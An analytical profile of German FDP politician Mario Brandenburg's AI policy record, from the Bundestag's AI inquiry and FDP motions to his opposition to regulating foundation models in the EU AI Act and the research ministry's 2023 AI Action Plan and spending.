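# Mario Brandenburg on AI policy, from the Bundestag's AI inquiry to the research ministry

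## Career and the Bundestag's AI inquiry, 2017 to 2021

Mario Brandenburg is a German software specialist and politician of the economically liberal Free Democratic Party (FDP). He sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 2017 to 2025. In his first term, he spoke for the FDP on technology policy and represented it on the parliament's inquiry into artificial intelligence. In his second term, he was a deputy to the federal minister of education and research for a little over two years.

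Brandenburg was born in 1983 in Bad Bergzabern, in Rhineland-Palatinate, and has a master's degree in business informatics. He joined the software company SAP as a working student in 2009. He stayed until 2017, by then as a cloud integration architect and consultant, according to *Mario Brandenburg*, his speaker biography for the Falling Walls science conference. He joined the FDP in 2010, won a seat on the local council of Rülzheim in 2014 and entered the Bundestag in 2017 on his party's list. After the 2021 election, he sat in the working group on digital innovation and infrastructure during coalition negotiations between the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the FDP.

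Thomas Sattelberger, an FDP colleague of Brandenburg's and former personnel director of Deutsche Telekom, became Parliamentary State Secretary at the research ministry in December 2021 and resigned in May 2022 for health and personal reasons. Conference biographies differ on whether Brandenburg succeeded him in June (Falling Walls) or July (Rise of AI's *Mario Brandenburg*). He also took over Sattelberger's brief for transfer, the German policy term for turning research into products and companies, and a seat on the supervisory board of the innovation agency SPRIND.

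A Parliamentary State Secretary is a member of the Bundestag who serves as a minister's political deputy and speaks for the ministry in parliament. From mid-2022, Brandenburg's official statements in that role were those of the research ministry, under the FDP minister Bettina Stark-Watzinger. Until the FDP entered government in December 2021, he was an opposition member and could express his own views, within the usual limits of party discipline.

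A second Brandenburg, Jens, held the same rank in the same ministry from 2021 to 2024. He is an FDP politician from Baden-Württemberg who has a doctorate and formerly worked at the Boston Consulting Group. In the previous term he had focused on higher education, vocational training and lifelong learning. Parliamentary papers usually distinguish the two men by region, "Südpfalz" for Mario and "Rhein-Neckar" for Jens, but some motions list Mario without a region, a few names away from Jens.

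In April 2024 Mario Brandenburg announced that he would not run for the Bundestag again. He lost his office when the coalition broke up that November. Rise of AI has since introduced him as a retired state secretary and an "outspoken optimist" about technology, and mentioned no new post.

### How the inquiry worked

An Enquete-Kommission is a study commission of members of parliament and outside experts. It can recommend laws but cannot pass them. The one on AI had 19 politicians and 19 experts and first met on 27 September 2018, as *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018), from the SPD-Fraktion (the party's group in the Bundestag), announced. Daniela Kolbe of the SPD chaired it. The members divided the work among six project groups, which covered the economy; the state; health; work, education and research; mobility; and the media. On 28 October 2020 they handed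 over their report, which the SPD-Fraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020) puts at more than 800 pages.

The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a membership list of 12 June 2020, names Brandenburg as a deputy in two of the inquiry's project groups, the economy and the media. Aljoscha Burchardt held the FDP's full seat in both. The list does not show whether Brandenburg was a full or deputy member of the commission as a whole, because rank in a project group is a poor guide to rank on the commission. René Röspel of the SPD, for example, chaired one project group and sat as a deputy in another.

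Brandenburg's public appearances suggest that he played a leading part in the inquiry. When it presented its results on 28 September 2020, one politician from each party summed up, and the programme, the Bundestag's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), lists him as the FDP's speaker. A month later, the results were handed to the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, and Brandenburg was the only FDP politician in the official photograph, held in the picture archive of the Bundestag (2020).

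### What Brandenburg wanted from it

Brandenburg gave the clearest statement of his own views from these years in a speech on 28 June 2018, when parliament debated setting up the inquiry. The Bundestag's plenary record (2018) contains the full text. Germany had gone out of the football World Cup the day before, four years after winning it, and he argued that a successful industrial revolution likewise does not guarantee a successful digital one. He said the FDP would vote for the inquiry but would have liked more groundwork. Canada, Britain, Finland, Japan, China and others already had national AI strategies.

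Brandenburg described AI as a change in how people write software, an "Informatics 2.0". The developer no longer has to know or understand the route to the goal, because the algorithm learns patterns through trial and repetition, much as a child does. He thought AI had a communication problem. People worried about their data and their jobs, and he thought politicians, scientists and companies had to answer with concrete benefits such as better diagnosis, fewer road deaths and faster public offices. He wanted open debate in order "to prove that fears of the future are superfluous", an aim that assumed one of the inquiry's findings in advance. In the same speech he warned that autonomous weapons could pose an unprecedented threat.

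Brandenburg argued that parliament had to define ethical guardrails in time, because otherwise the big technology companies would write their own, and a parliament could not accept that, however honourable their motives. But the FDP did not want to regulate in anticipation. If lawmakers had rushed to regulate after the first accident in Carl Benz's new vehicle, he said, people might still be riding to hospital on horseback. The party preferred regulatory sandboxes, which he described as controlled but only lightly regulated test environments where researchers could try out new findings before lawmakers decided whether to step in.

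The two demands are compatible if the guardrails are principles and the statutes come later, after testing. The car analogy is weaker than he suggested. Waiting to legislate does little harm when early accidents are small and lawmakers can correct course afterwards. Autonomous weapons, Brandenburg's own example, may meet neither condition.

According to the stenographic record, some Social Democrats and a Green applauded the passage about parliament and the technology companies. Some Social Democrats also applauded his statement that algorithms should assist people and not replace them, as did members of the CDU/CSU, the conservative bloc then governing with the Social Democrats. Only the FDP applauded his remarks on sandboxes and Carl Benz.

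Kolbe took nearly the opposite view of timing. She argued that there would be less discrimination in future if lawmakers regulated algorithms properly from the outset, and that this was perhaps the last moment to act. Her example was software in Pennsylvania that estimated for judges how likely a prisoner was to reoffend. She said skin colour weighed heavily in the result. Petra Sitte of the Left Party added that some questions needed quick answers because the technology had long been in use, and she feared that the inquiry's results would be ignored. Anna Christmann of the Greens objected to the inquiry meeting in private and did not want the government to use it as an excuse to delay projects it had already announced.

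### The report and the parties' verdicts

The inquiry's position on regulation was closer to Brandenburg's than the 2018 debate might have suggested. In the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), the group on work, education and research concluded that AI moves too fast and has too many uses for detailed legislation, and that lawmakers should concentrate on the essential framework and on enabling those who set standards. The group also noted that only 6 percent of German companies were using AI in 2020, so there was not yet much use to regulate.

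Brandenburg's economy group also discussed sandboxes, support for start-ups, ambitious "moonshot" projects and shared data spaces, according to its interim summary, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019). A minority in the group held that the state should not support AI as such, but fund only AI that serves the common good.

The FDP nevertheless described its conclusion as mixed, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021), the printed record of a research committee meeting on 18 November 2020. Brandenburg was one of the committee's six rapporteurs, but the record attributes opinions only to parliamentary groups, so this was the FDP's view and only presumably his. The group was pleased that every party now had someone who had dealt seriously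 with AI. It complained that the tone still dwelt on danger, with the word "risk" occurring twice as often as "opportunity". It also argued that founders and AI researchers needed more than the balancing of interests that parliament had ordered.

A word count is weak evidence, because anyone who writes about reducing a risk has to use the word, whatever they recommend. The group's other complaint was better, and sounds like it came from someone who had built software for a living. It pointed out that after two years the inquiry had produced a PDF that machines could not read, with no website or dashboard, which was of little use to start-ups. It said a future commission should decide at the start whether it was writing for parliament or for the public, and budget for both if in doubt.

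Others thought the balance was about right. The CDU/CSU praised it and cited surveys by the digital industry association Bitkom, in which the share of Germans who saw AI as an opportunity rose from 48 percent in 2018 to 62 percent in 2020. It also pointed to the inquiry's recommendations on liability, which took the technology's users into account. Bitkom (2020) called the report a mammoth work and a lasting reference, and did not object that it was too gloomy for business.

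The parties of the left differed from the FDP mainly over work, data and what the state should pay for:

- **The SPD** treated employment as the central theme. In the SPD-Fraktion's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020) it insisted that "good work" had to remain secure as AI spread. In the committee it gave employers a particular responsibility for training their staff. It rejected the use of AI to monitor pupils' behaviour or to grade them, and wanted assessment left to teachers.
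- **The Left** agreed that AI research needed more public money, but wanted some of it for research on how AI fits into society and for a fund for social innovation, which the inquiry also recommended. It filed a dissenting opinion against the majority on schools, because it opposed processing learners' personal data for personalised AI analysis. It also singled out for praise a recommendation to oblige social networks by law to open data to researchers.
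- **The Greens** dissented on research. They had wanted a separate project group for it, and said that the improvised task force that took its place could not analyse Germany's strengths and weaknesses in any detail.

The FDP and the CDU/CSU had little to disagree about on transfer, the FDP's favourite theme, because both wanted more of it. The FDP wanted to achieve this by giving researchers more freedom. When asked in the committee about a transfer fund, the government replied that it did not plan one and would develop "application hubs" for fields such as health and autonomous driving.

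### The motion on public administration, September 2020

The FDP made its own proposals before the final report came out. On 3 September 2020 its parliamentary group (FDP-Fraktion) adopted a resolution, *Verwaltung und Behörden zu starken Dienstleistern machen* (2020), on using AI to turn public offices into strong service providers. Five days later it tabled the text in the Bundestag as a motion. Frank Sitta signed first and Mario Brandenburg second; Jens Brandenburg's name is further down. Because it is a joint party text, no single demand in it can safely be attributed to Mario Brandenburg personally.

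The FDP parliamentary group argued that the German state had missed out on the AI boom. Voice assistants could take routine calls to public offices, and text recognition software could sort, check and file applications. The government's 2018 AI strategy treated such uses as one item among many. The FDP therefore demanded a separate AI strategy for public administration. It warned that without one, individual authorities could build different systems for much the same purpose, which would make it considerably harder to check the use of AI systematically against legal or ethical criteria.

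Many of the group's recommendations concerned basic infrastructure and administration, including simpler and pooled procurement, staff training, common data formats, computing power that offices at every level could share, and a digital ministry to coordinate the work. The group also wanted data protection and human rights designed into the systems from the start, and it rejected mass surveillance.

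The FDP group noted that German administrative procedure law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had rules for fully automated decisions, but none on quality, transparency or discrimination for systems that only advise an official. It asked the government to examine how to adjust both laws, and to work towards common standards, certificates and quality controls for AI in the public sector. The FDP was therefore willing to see early rules for the state's own use of AI.

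Another demand, which Brandenburg signed, is hard to reconcile with his 2018 position that algorithms should assist and not replace. The group wanted officials to check, for every new rule on administrative procedure, whether machines could do the work, and to reserve tasks for humans only where legal or practical reasons made that unavoidable. The group presented this as relief for staff, who would have more time for real casework, but it is still a presumption in favour of automation.

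### The motion on AI applications, April 2021

Brandenburg was the first signatory of the broader motion that followed on 13 April 2021, the FDP-Fraktion's *Technologische Mündigkeit gewährleisten* (2021). The title means roughly "ensuring technological maturity", where maturity is citizens' ability to judge technology for themselves. Jens Brandenburg, Sattelberger and Stark-Watzinger also signed, so the signatories included the later minister and all three of her Parliamentary State Secretaries. This motion, too, is a joint text and contains 18 demands.

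The first complaint was an old one, as Brandenburg had been the first signatory of an FDP motion in November 2018 that asked the government to focus its AI strategy on results (Bundestag, 2019). The group now objected that the strategy was behind schedule, its projects were uncoordinated, and there were still no clear criteria for measuring what the government had achieved since 2018. It suggested that Germany build on its strengths, such as methods that work with small amounts of data.

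On education, the group called for data literacy within existing school subjects, experimental spaces in all educational institutions, and public campaigns modelled on Finland's free online course "Elements of AI". Its demands on business included venture capital through public funds, easier patents, and conduct rules for dominant platforms. The sandbox proposal was more concrete than in the 2018 speech, with a particular hospital or stretch of motorway as the test site. For research data, the group asked for graded, voluntary and revocable consent, the model that the inquiry had agreed on for health data and that the Left had praised in the committee.

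The group proposed giving people affected by an AI system's results a "digital package leaflet", like the sheet in a box of medicine. It would list the categories of data the system takes in and puts out. How the system works would stay a trade secret. The group argued that the leaflet, together with existing access rights under the GDPR, would be enough for people to understand and judge a result.

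That seems doubtful. In Kolbe's example, the prisoner would learn from a leaflet that the software used his record, his age and perhaps his address to produce a risk score. He would not learn how much the address counted, which he would need to know to contest the score. The leaflet would help someone decide whether to hand over data, but the group promised more than that.

The seventeenth demand comes closest to the later disputes over European law. The group opposed ex-ante regulation, meaning general rules that a system must satisfy before anyone may use it. It wanted certification to start from existing standards for ordinary software and products, with new ones only where needed. "AI is not a risk technology", the signatories wrote, but some fields of use are risky. In those fields, they wanted the government to examine the need for rules, close gaps in liability where necessary and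 set requirements for how systems work. In practice, such requirements would also bind developers in advance, but only in particular fields. Brandenburg later drew the same distinction between a technology and its uses in the debate on the EU's AI Act.

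## Regulating uses of AI rather than foundation models

On 29 November 2023, Brandenburg told the Bundestag's research committee that regulating foundation models was neither sensible nor useful. Foundation models, such as GPT-4, which then ran the paid version of ChatGPT, are large AI models that developers train on broad data and others adapt to many uses. The EU was days away from agreeing on its AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk and attaches heavier duties to the riskier ones. Negotiators still disagreed over whether the law should also bind the companies that build foundation models, regardless of how the models are used.

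Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU had asked where the talks stood, and said Germany should want to be world champion in AI research and jobs, not in regulation. According to the Bundestag's verbatim minutes, *Wortprotokoll der 61. Sitzung* (2023), Brandenburg replied that his ministry fully agreed with a joint paper by Germany, France and Italy, which opposed strict rules for foundation models. He criticised judging a model by its size, because legislation is slow and a megabyte was once large too. He also thought a workable decision mattered far more than a fast one, even though the EU Council presidency was about to change.

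He presented his support for the joint paper as "our position", so it is the ministry's line, though nothing suggests that he disagreed with it. He expressed his doubt about size in the first person singular, so that is closer to a personal view. He also told the committee that the research ministry gave input on the Act but did not lead the negotiations.

His earlier statements are consistent with this. On 21 April 2021, the day the European Commission proposed the Act, he contributed one sentence to the ALDE Party's *Artificial intelligence* (2021), a set of short comments by European liberals. He said smart regulation should empower people to live their own way "with or without Artificial Intelligence". Hardly anyone would object to that, and a later speech by Germany's digital ministry also called for smart regulation. The FDP motion of 13 April is more informative because it distinguishes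 between a technology and its uses.

His party therefore held this position well before ChatGPT appeared and before the dispute of late 2023. In January 2023 the FDP-Fraktion's *Positionspapier KI-Verordnung* (2023) also requested a "learning" regulation. The law should not class a system as high-risk if it posed no risk to fundamental rights, health or product safety, and the Commission should be able to downgrade systems as technology changed. The parliamentary group issued this paper while he was in the ministry, and it is not evidence of his own view.

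### What the three governments proposed

The joint paper came out of a breakdown in the trilogue, the closed negotiations where the European Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission settle a law's final text. At a technical meeting of the Council on 9 November 2023, some member states objected to any rules for foundation models. According to *AI Act at risk* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The firm described a sudden reversal by Germany, France and Italy under pressure from national AI companies, above all Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France.

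Reuters obtained the three governments' paper later that month. It proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Its main argument was that the risks lie in the application of AI, not in the technology itself.

Developers would have to publish model cards, which give details about a model, according to The Paypers' *France, Germany, and Italy agree on AI regulation*. The news site The Local reported that the code would cover small providers as well as large ones, because the governments feared that customers would otherwise trust the small ones less. Although the code was called "mandatory", breaking it would bring no sanctions at first.

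The paper required model makers to provide model cards, so it did regulate foundation models a little. Taken literally, Brandenburg's statement went further than the text he endorsed. Two weeks earlier, Anna Christmann, the economics ministry's commissioner for the digital economy, had told the digital committee that the government wanted to separate the use of models from their development. Transparency rules would apply to development and the main body of the Act to use, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023). Brandenburg probably meant the same thing and put it more bluntly.

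The position also had support beyond the FDP. Christmann, speaking for the Greens in the research committee on 29 November, welcomed the agreement with France and Italy as an important success.

### The case for duties on model makers

The day before Brandenburg spoke, AI experts had warned the German government in an open letter that an AI Act that left out foundation models would be a historic failure. Legal scholars Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute and Philipp Hacker of the European University Viadrina set out the reasons at a press briefing on 7 December, while the negotiators were still in session. The Science Media Center's *AI Act* (2023) is the transcript of that briefing.

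Wachter argued that a fault in a foundation model reaches every product built on it. She compared the model to a mountain spring that supplies many homes. If the water contains lead, it makes little sense to require a filter in every kitchen and leave the spring alone. She wanted duties to cover both foundation models and their uses, because the companies that build applications and the people who use them can also cause harm.

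Hacker turned this into an economic argument. Europe had only a handful of foundation model companies, and far more that built on other firms' models or used different kinds of AI. If the law exempted the model makers, everyone downstream would have to find and correct the faults, and a thousand firms would each have to fix the same error. He thought the three governments had misjudged Europe's economic interest.

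Many of those firms would also be unable to do the work. Wachter compared outside testing through a model's public interface to inspecting a house by questioning the doorman. A tester can ask the model how to build a bomb and check the response, but cannot inspect the model itself. She was talking about auditors, but a small company that rents a model is in much the same position. It can test the outputs that matter for its own product, but it cannot examine the training data or change how the developer trained the model.

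The Act's critics usually objected to its cost. Hacker cited a new study by the Future Society, a non-profit organisation, on models that take at least 10²⁴ calculations to train. Developing such a model cost about 60 million euros, and complying with Parliament's proposal would add around 1 percent. This is a good argument for imposing duties on the largest models but a weaker one for small models, because the cost of paperwork does not shrink in proportion to the training budget.

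Neither scholar trusted codes of conduct. Both pointed out that Elon Musk had simply taken Twitter out of the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. Hacker had some sympathy for the governments' motives. He suspected they wanted to show investors that Europe stood for more than regulation, but he thought subsidies and "safe harbours", technical standards that protect the companies following them from legal trouble, would do this better.

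Deliberate misuse is the hardest case for Brandenburg's position. Hacker worried about models that help people write malware or prepare biological and chemical attacks. Regulating uses works when the law can hold a hospital, bank or employer responsible, but a terrorist will not register a high-risk application. The developer is often the only party that can test the model for such abilities before release and build in safeguards.

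The best argument for regulating uses instead is that nobody can foresee everything a general model will do, so rules for developers will either be vague or cover harmless work. Wachter thought this argument worked against those who used it, because a technology with too many uses for its maker to estimate the risks is high-risk by definition. That goes too far, since electricity also has countless uses. But a developer can test for a few severe dangers without foreseeing every use.

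### Petra Sitte and the research exemption

In the research committee, Petra Sitte of the Left Party raised the separate problem that the Act would not cover AI models used in research. She understood that academic freedom was at stake, but said other scientists had to be able to check research results, and asked whether they could still do so in good time when the results came from AI. She had also noticed more joint projects between companies and research institutions, and worried that companies could use them to avoid the rules. In health care, she said, results that nobody could properly check were a risk in themselves. She asked whether the negotiators should return to the question.

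Brandenburg replied that a considerable share of the ministry's research funding went into explainable AI, meaning methods that show why a system reached its result. He cited Aleph Alpha, whose model marked the passages behind an answer in graded colours. He believed the German Research Foundation (DFG) was also working on a guideline to make explainability part of research funding. He wanted to see first what kind of AI Act would emerge from the negotiations, and whether there would be one at all. A research data law or other measures might help later, he said.

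That answers part of her first question. An explanation helps a scientist judge whether a result is plausible, but repeating the work also requires access to the data and the same version of the model. He said nothing specific about companies avoiding the rules, and funding explainable AI would not close a legal loophole.

The final Act closes much of this gap. Article 2 exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions. A company that develops a diagnostic tool with a university therefore comes under the Act once it sells the tool. The Act does not resolve Sitte's worry about health research, because a flawed finding can influence treatment even if no one sells an AI product.

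### What the Act adopted

Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. It imposes two levels of binding duties on makers of "general-purpose AI models", its term for foundation models.

Every provider has to keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack, and evaluate it, including with tests designed to make it misbehave.

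The duties are binding, which the three governments had opposed. Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But most of the basic duties concern transparency, which Christmann had said the German government would accept.

A compute threshold helps decide which models belong on the upper level. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Engineers estimate that total with a rule of thumb:

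training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. The six is the approximate number of calculations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

A model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) and 10 trillion training tokens (10¹³) therefore needs 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold. Doubling either number gives 1.2 × 10²⁵, enough for the law to presume systemic risk, and doubling both gives 2.4 × 10²⁵. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, as many large ones do, the rule counts only the active parameters, so a model with a very large total number of parameters can still fall below the threshold.

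A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as capabilities, the size and quality of the training data and the number of users. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a secondary rule that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

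### How well the megabyte objection holds up

Brandenburg's comparison was loose, since megabytes measure storage and the Act's threshold is based on the computation used in training. His objection does not depend on that detail, because any fixed number in a fast-moving field will become outdated, and this one does so in two ways.

As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford 10²⁵ calculations, and the law starts to cover models that have become ordinary, which is the megabyte problem. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because developers can build equally capable models with fewer calculations. If the number needed halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ calculations today would take 5 × 10²⁴ in three years and fall below the threshold, though it would be just as dangerous.

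Raising the threshold would solve the first problem but make the second worse. The Commission therefore also needs its power to designate dangerous models below the threshold. With both powers, the Act is a reasonable answer to Brandenburg. It is also much like the "learning" regulation that his party, the FDP, had asked for, except that the FDP had only mentioned making the rules lighter.

His remaining objection concerns speed. The Commission has to notice that a model is dangerous before it can designate it, and changing the threshold takes months. Expectations can become outdated quickly, as Hacker's own did. In December 2023 he said it was unclear whether any model would ever reach 10²⁶, the threshold the Spanish Council presidency had first suggested. According to outside estimates, the first models had exceeded it by 2025. Hacker had wanted a threshold of 10²⁴, to be certain of covering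 the leading models of the day.

Hacker defended compute only as a rough indicator for lawmakers to use until researchers could reliably measure how dangerous a model was. Wachter was closer to Brandenburg on this point, since she did not care how large a model was if it could spread disinformation or discriminate on a massive scale. But she concluded that lawmakers should look at small models too, while Brandenburg concluded that they should leave foundation models alone. Doubts about size as a measure do not favour his conclusion over hers. His also depends on the claim that the risks lie in the uses, which is the claim that Wachter's spring analogy and Hacker's misuse cases challenge most.

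Wachter also partly agreed with him on timing. She said that waiting until January would not be a problem if it produced a proper law, but she feared that a delay into the 2024 European elections could stop the Act from passing at all. In the end, lawmakers decided quickly and postponed much of what would make the decision workable. The code of practice on how model makers can meet their duties appeared in July 2025, weeks before those duties took effect.

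### The Act since 2025

Brandenburg's statement to the committee is his last known one on the Act, but his party kept making the argument. On 10 February 2025, two weeks before a federal election, its parliamentary leader Christian Dürr said the Act had to go back to the "assembly hall". In the FDP's *Deutschland droht den Anschluss zu verlieren* (2025), he demanded that the law exempt foundation models entirely and cover only finished products. He also wanted no requirements on the research and development phase, which the Act already largely exempted.

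In 2025 Dürr argued more broadly that business models should come first and regulation second, which recalls Brandenburg's 2018 remarks about Carl Benz. The FDP then failed to win any seats. Others continued to press for changes. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, called in a resolution for a review of the EU's AI rules, and the Bundesregierung (2026) replied in April 2026.

The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The threshold was still 10²⁵ when the duties took effect. A later change is possible, but Germany could not make one on its own.

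Germany had until August 2025 to appoint authorities for the rest of the Act, and was almost a year late. The Bundestag took up the government's bill on 11 June 2026 (Hausding, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026) and passed it. The law made the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks, the central contact point and supervisor for AI (ntv, *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland*, 2026). The Bundesrat cleared it in July.

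The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced on 29 July that it was taking on the supervisory role with immediate effect. In *KI-MIG*, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, welcomed the decision to concentrate supervision in one agency and called for it to build up capable oversight quickly. The European Commission supervises the model makers, so the German agency deals mainly with the rules for uses, which Brandenburg's side had always accepted.

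### Catastrophic risk

In the speeches, motions and committee statements consulted, Brandenburg does not discuss catastrophic AI risk, meaning mass deaths or humans losing control of AI. His 2018 warning about autonomous weapons comes closest. He may well have discussed the subject elsewhere.

Two joint motions touch on related subjects. In the 2020 motion, on public administration, the FDP-Fraktion described how some states were using AI to expand surveillance and make "dystopian" ideas of the transparent citizen a reality. In the 2021 motion, it wrote that humans must always have the final decision. Both motions concern how people and governments use AI, and neither covers systems that their operators cannot control.

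On 29 November 2023, Jarzombek mentioned the public argument over whether humanity was close to extinction, and Stephan Seiter of the FDP rejected "doomsday scenarios", by which he meant mass unemployment. Brandenburg addressed neither remark in his replies. Seiter's view is not evidence of Brandenburg's, and because it concerned unemployment, it would reveal little about Brandenburg's view of extinction even if he shared it.

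Other ministries handled the subject for the government. Earlier that month, Britain had held the first international summit on AI safety, which dealt mainly with severe risks from the most advanced models. Officials from the digital and economics ministries reported on it to the digital committee, according to the Bundestag's minutes. Benjamin Brake of the FDP-led digital ministry said his side had worked beforehand to get AI's opportunities onto the agenda. Christmann thought the focus on the most advanced models was important, but wanted governments to watch the effects of existing models just as closely.

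## The 2023 AI Action Plan and public money for research

Brandenburg came to the research committee on 29 November 2023 mainly to present two of his ministry's action plans, one for AI and one for robotics. The research ministry (BMBF) had published the AI Action Plan on 7 November, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT.

According to the Bundestag's minutes, he began by saying that Germany had excellent research, many bright young people, and good computers that could be better. Only 15 percent of companies used AI, but two thirds had recognised its potential for themselves and were looking into it, which he thought pointed in the right direction. About half of all companies were therefore interested but had not yet acted.

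He told the committee that the plan covered what one ministry could do quickly within its own remit, and was not meant to be a new AI strategy for the federal government, whose existing strategy dated from 2018. He sorted the plan's 50 measures under infrastructure, transfer and conditions for success, and described only a few of them. The government's original goal of 100 additional AI professorships had risen to 150, so that young people all over the country could study the subject.

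He said Germany had computing capacity but did not always distribute it well. He wanted to let start-ups test and train early models on public computers, so that they would not depend on American "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies. They could use the computers only for pre-commercial work, because EU state-aid law restricts subsidies that favour individual companies in the market. This is a serious limit, because a start-up would need another supplier once it had paying customers, and the American cloud companies would be the obvious choice.

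A new funding line was meant to make generative AI more resilient and robust, so that systems still work when they face unusual inputs or deliberate attacks. Brandenburg said the older lines had dealt with classical AI, such as recommender systems, and so left a gap. In the plan, the BMBF described the new line more broadly, as research on flexible, resilient and efficient machine-learning models. Brandenburg also announced a workshop with France in Brussels in January 2024, where leading researchers would look for projects and computing power to share. Other "like-minded states", inside or outside the EU, could join.

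### His answer to shrinking budgets

Marc Jongen of the AfD, a far-right opposition party, pointed out that several other ministries planned to cut their AI spending in 2024 and asked how the government would still reach its goals. Brandenburg declined to comment on other ministries' cuts. He said more money would of course be nicer, but in such times one also had to think about efficiency.

He suggested that the state could become an early customer for AI companies, an idea he credited to Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU. His ministry could also manage its computers better and make them more accessible. It could also supply data, because it helped fund the National Research Data Infrastructure (NFDI), a network that makes scientific data easier to find and use.

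These were sensible ideas, but a research ministry could do only part of the work. It buys little software, and the large public customers would be tax offices, job centres and local authorities, which answer to other ministries, the states or the municipalities. The BMBF's own contribution was modest. It planned to try out generative AI internally by the end of 2023 and in its dealings with the public by summer 2024. The NFDI dated from 2019, and the law meant to improve access to research data did not exist yet.

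### Old projects and new ones

Jarzombek called the plan "a simulation of government work". He read out two headlines from the news service Research.Table: that the plan was a list of old projects, and that the ministry could not explain what in it was new and real. He worried that Germany was becoming dependent on yet another technology it did not control, and said the leadership crisis at OpenAI a week earlier had shown how risky that was. He said that, as far as he could tell, the government had one new funding line to offer and should discuss that instead of inflating it into a plan.

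The KI Bundesverband (2023), an association of about 400 German AI companies, was friendlier, welcoming the plan as a clear stocktaking and an important commitment. But it similarly objected that there was no cross-ministry strategy to organise the contributions from other ministries that the BMBF itself had said the plan needed to succeed. It also said the plan lacked concrete measures and reliable figures by which anyone could later judge it.

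Brandenburg did not respond to the charge of simulation, leaving the coalition's members to defend the plan. Holger Mann (2023), in *Die deutsche Antwort auf ChatGPT*, had already praised it for the SPD on the day it appeared, saying it backed its goals with concrete measures. In the committee he added that the coalition had multiplied the available money within half a term. Anna Christmann of the Greens answered Jarzombek's "hot air" charge by saying that the previous government, led by his own party, had promised five billion euros for AI and spent "a good billion". She thought the 2018 strategy had made good points in very general terms, and that ministries were now turning them into action.

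The plan itself largely settles the argument over how much of it was new. In it, the BMBF counted 50 measures that were already running and promised at least 20 more, so the widely quoted figure of 50 referred to existing projects. The 150 professorships were also among the existing measures, and the government had reached its original target of 100 by May 2022, before Brandenburg took office. The JUPITER supercomputer and the Franco-German research programme were also under way before the plan.

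The new items included the funding line on robust models, research groups led by women, AI models for environmental and climate science, and a test environment for generative AI in IT security. Some of them moved forward. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Hochschulbildung* (2024), the federal government's reply to questions from the CDU/CSU, lists recent calls for research proposals on secure AI, the after-effects of infections and digital health, all of which appear in the plan. The list gives only examples, and the line on robust models is not among them. The government did not expect to spend money on the resulting projects until 2025.

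Jarzombek was right that the ministry had presented much existing work as a response to ChatGPT, but that doesn't make the work worthless. Professorships and research centres need many years of steady funding, so replacing them after every breakthrough would do more damage than listing them again.

### What the money shows

The ministry's own AI spending had grown fast. The table shows the plan's figures and, where available, the government's figures from August 2024, all in millions of euros.

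| Year | Plan | Type of figure in the plan | Later figure |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 2019 | 41.9 | actual | |
| 2020 | 85.7 | actual | |
| 2021 | 120.2 | actual | |
| 2022 | 280.4 | actual | about 280 |
| 2023 | 427.2 | target | over 405 |
| 2024 | 483.3 | target | |

In 2022, the ministry spent more on AI than in the previous four years combined, so Mann's claim that the coalition had multiplied the funding holds for this ministry. The budget more than tripled from 2021, the old coalition's last year, to 2023. The SPD later cited a more than fourfold increase, but it counted from 2020 and so included growth under the previous government.

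The figure of "over 1.6 billion euros" for the legislative term is harder to confirm. The amounts for 2022 to 2024 add up to only 1.19 billion. The ministry probably also counted about 410 million for 2025, since the term was due to run until that autumn. But the coalition broke up in November 2024 without passing a budget for 2025. The documented total for the coalition's first two full years is about 685 million euros. This assumes that the 405 million the government said it had "made available" for 2023 was actually spent, which is probable because its figure for 2022 matches actual spending.

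Spending on individual programmes fell further short of plans. The federal and state governments had set aside 33 million euros a year for AI in higher education. Spending reached 37 million in 2022, partly because of projects delayed from 2021, but fell to 24 million in 2023 and was less than 11 million in 2024 up to mid-August.

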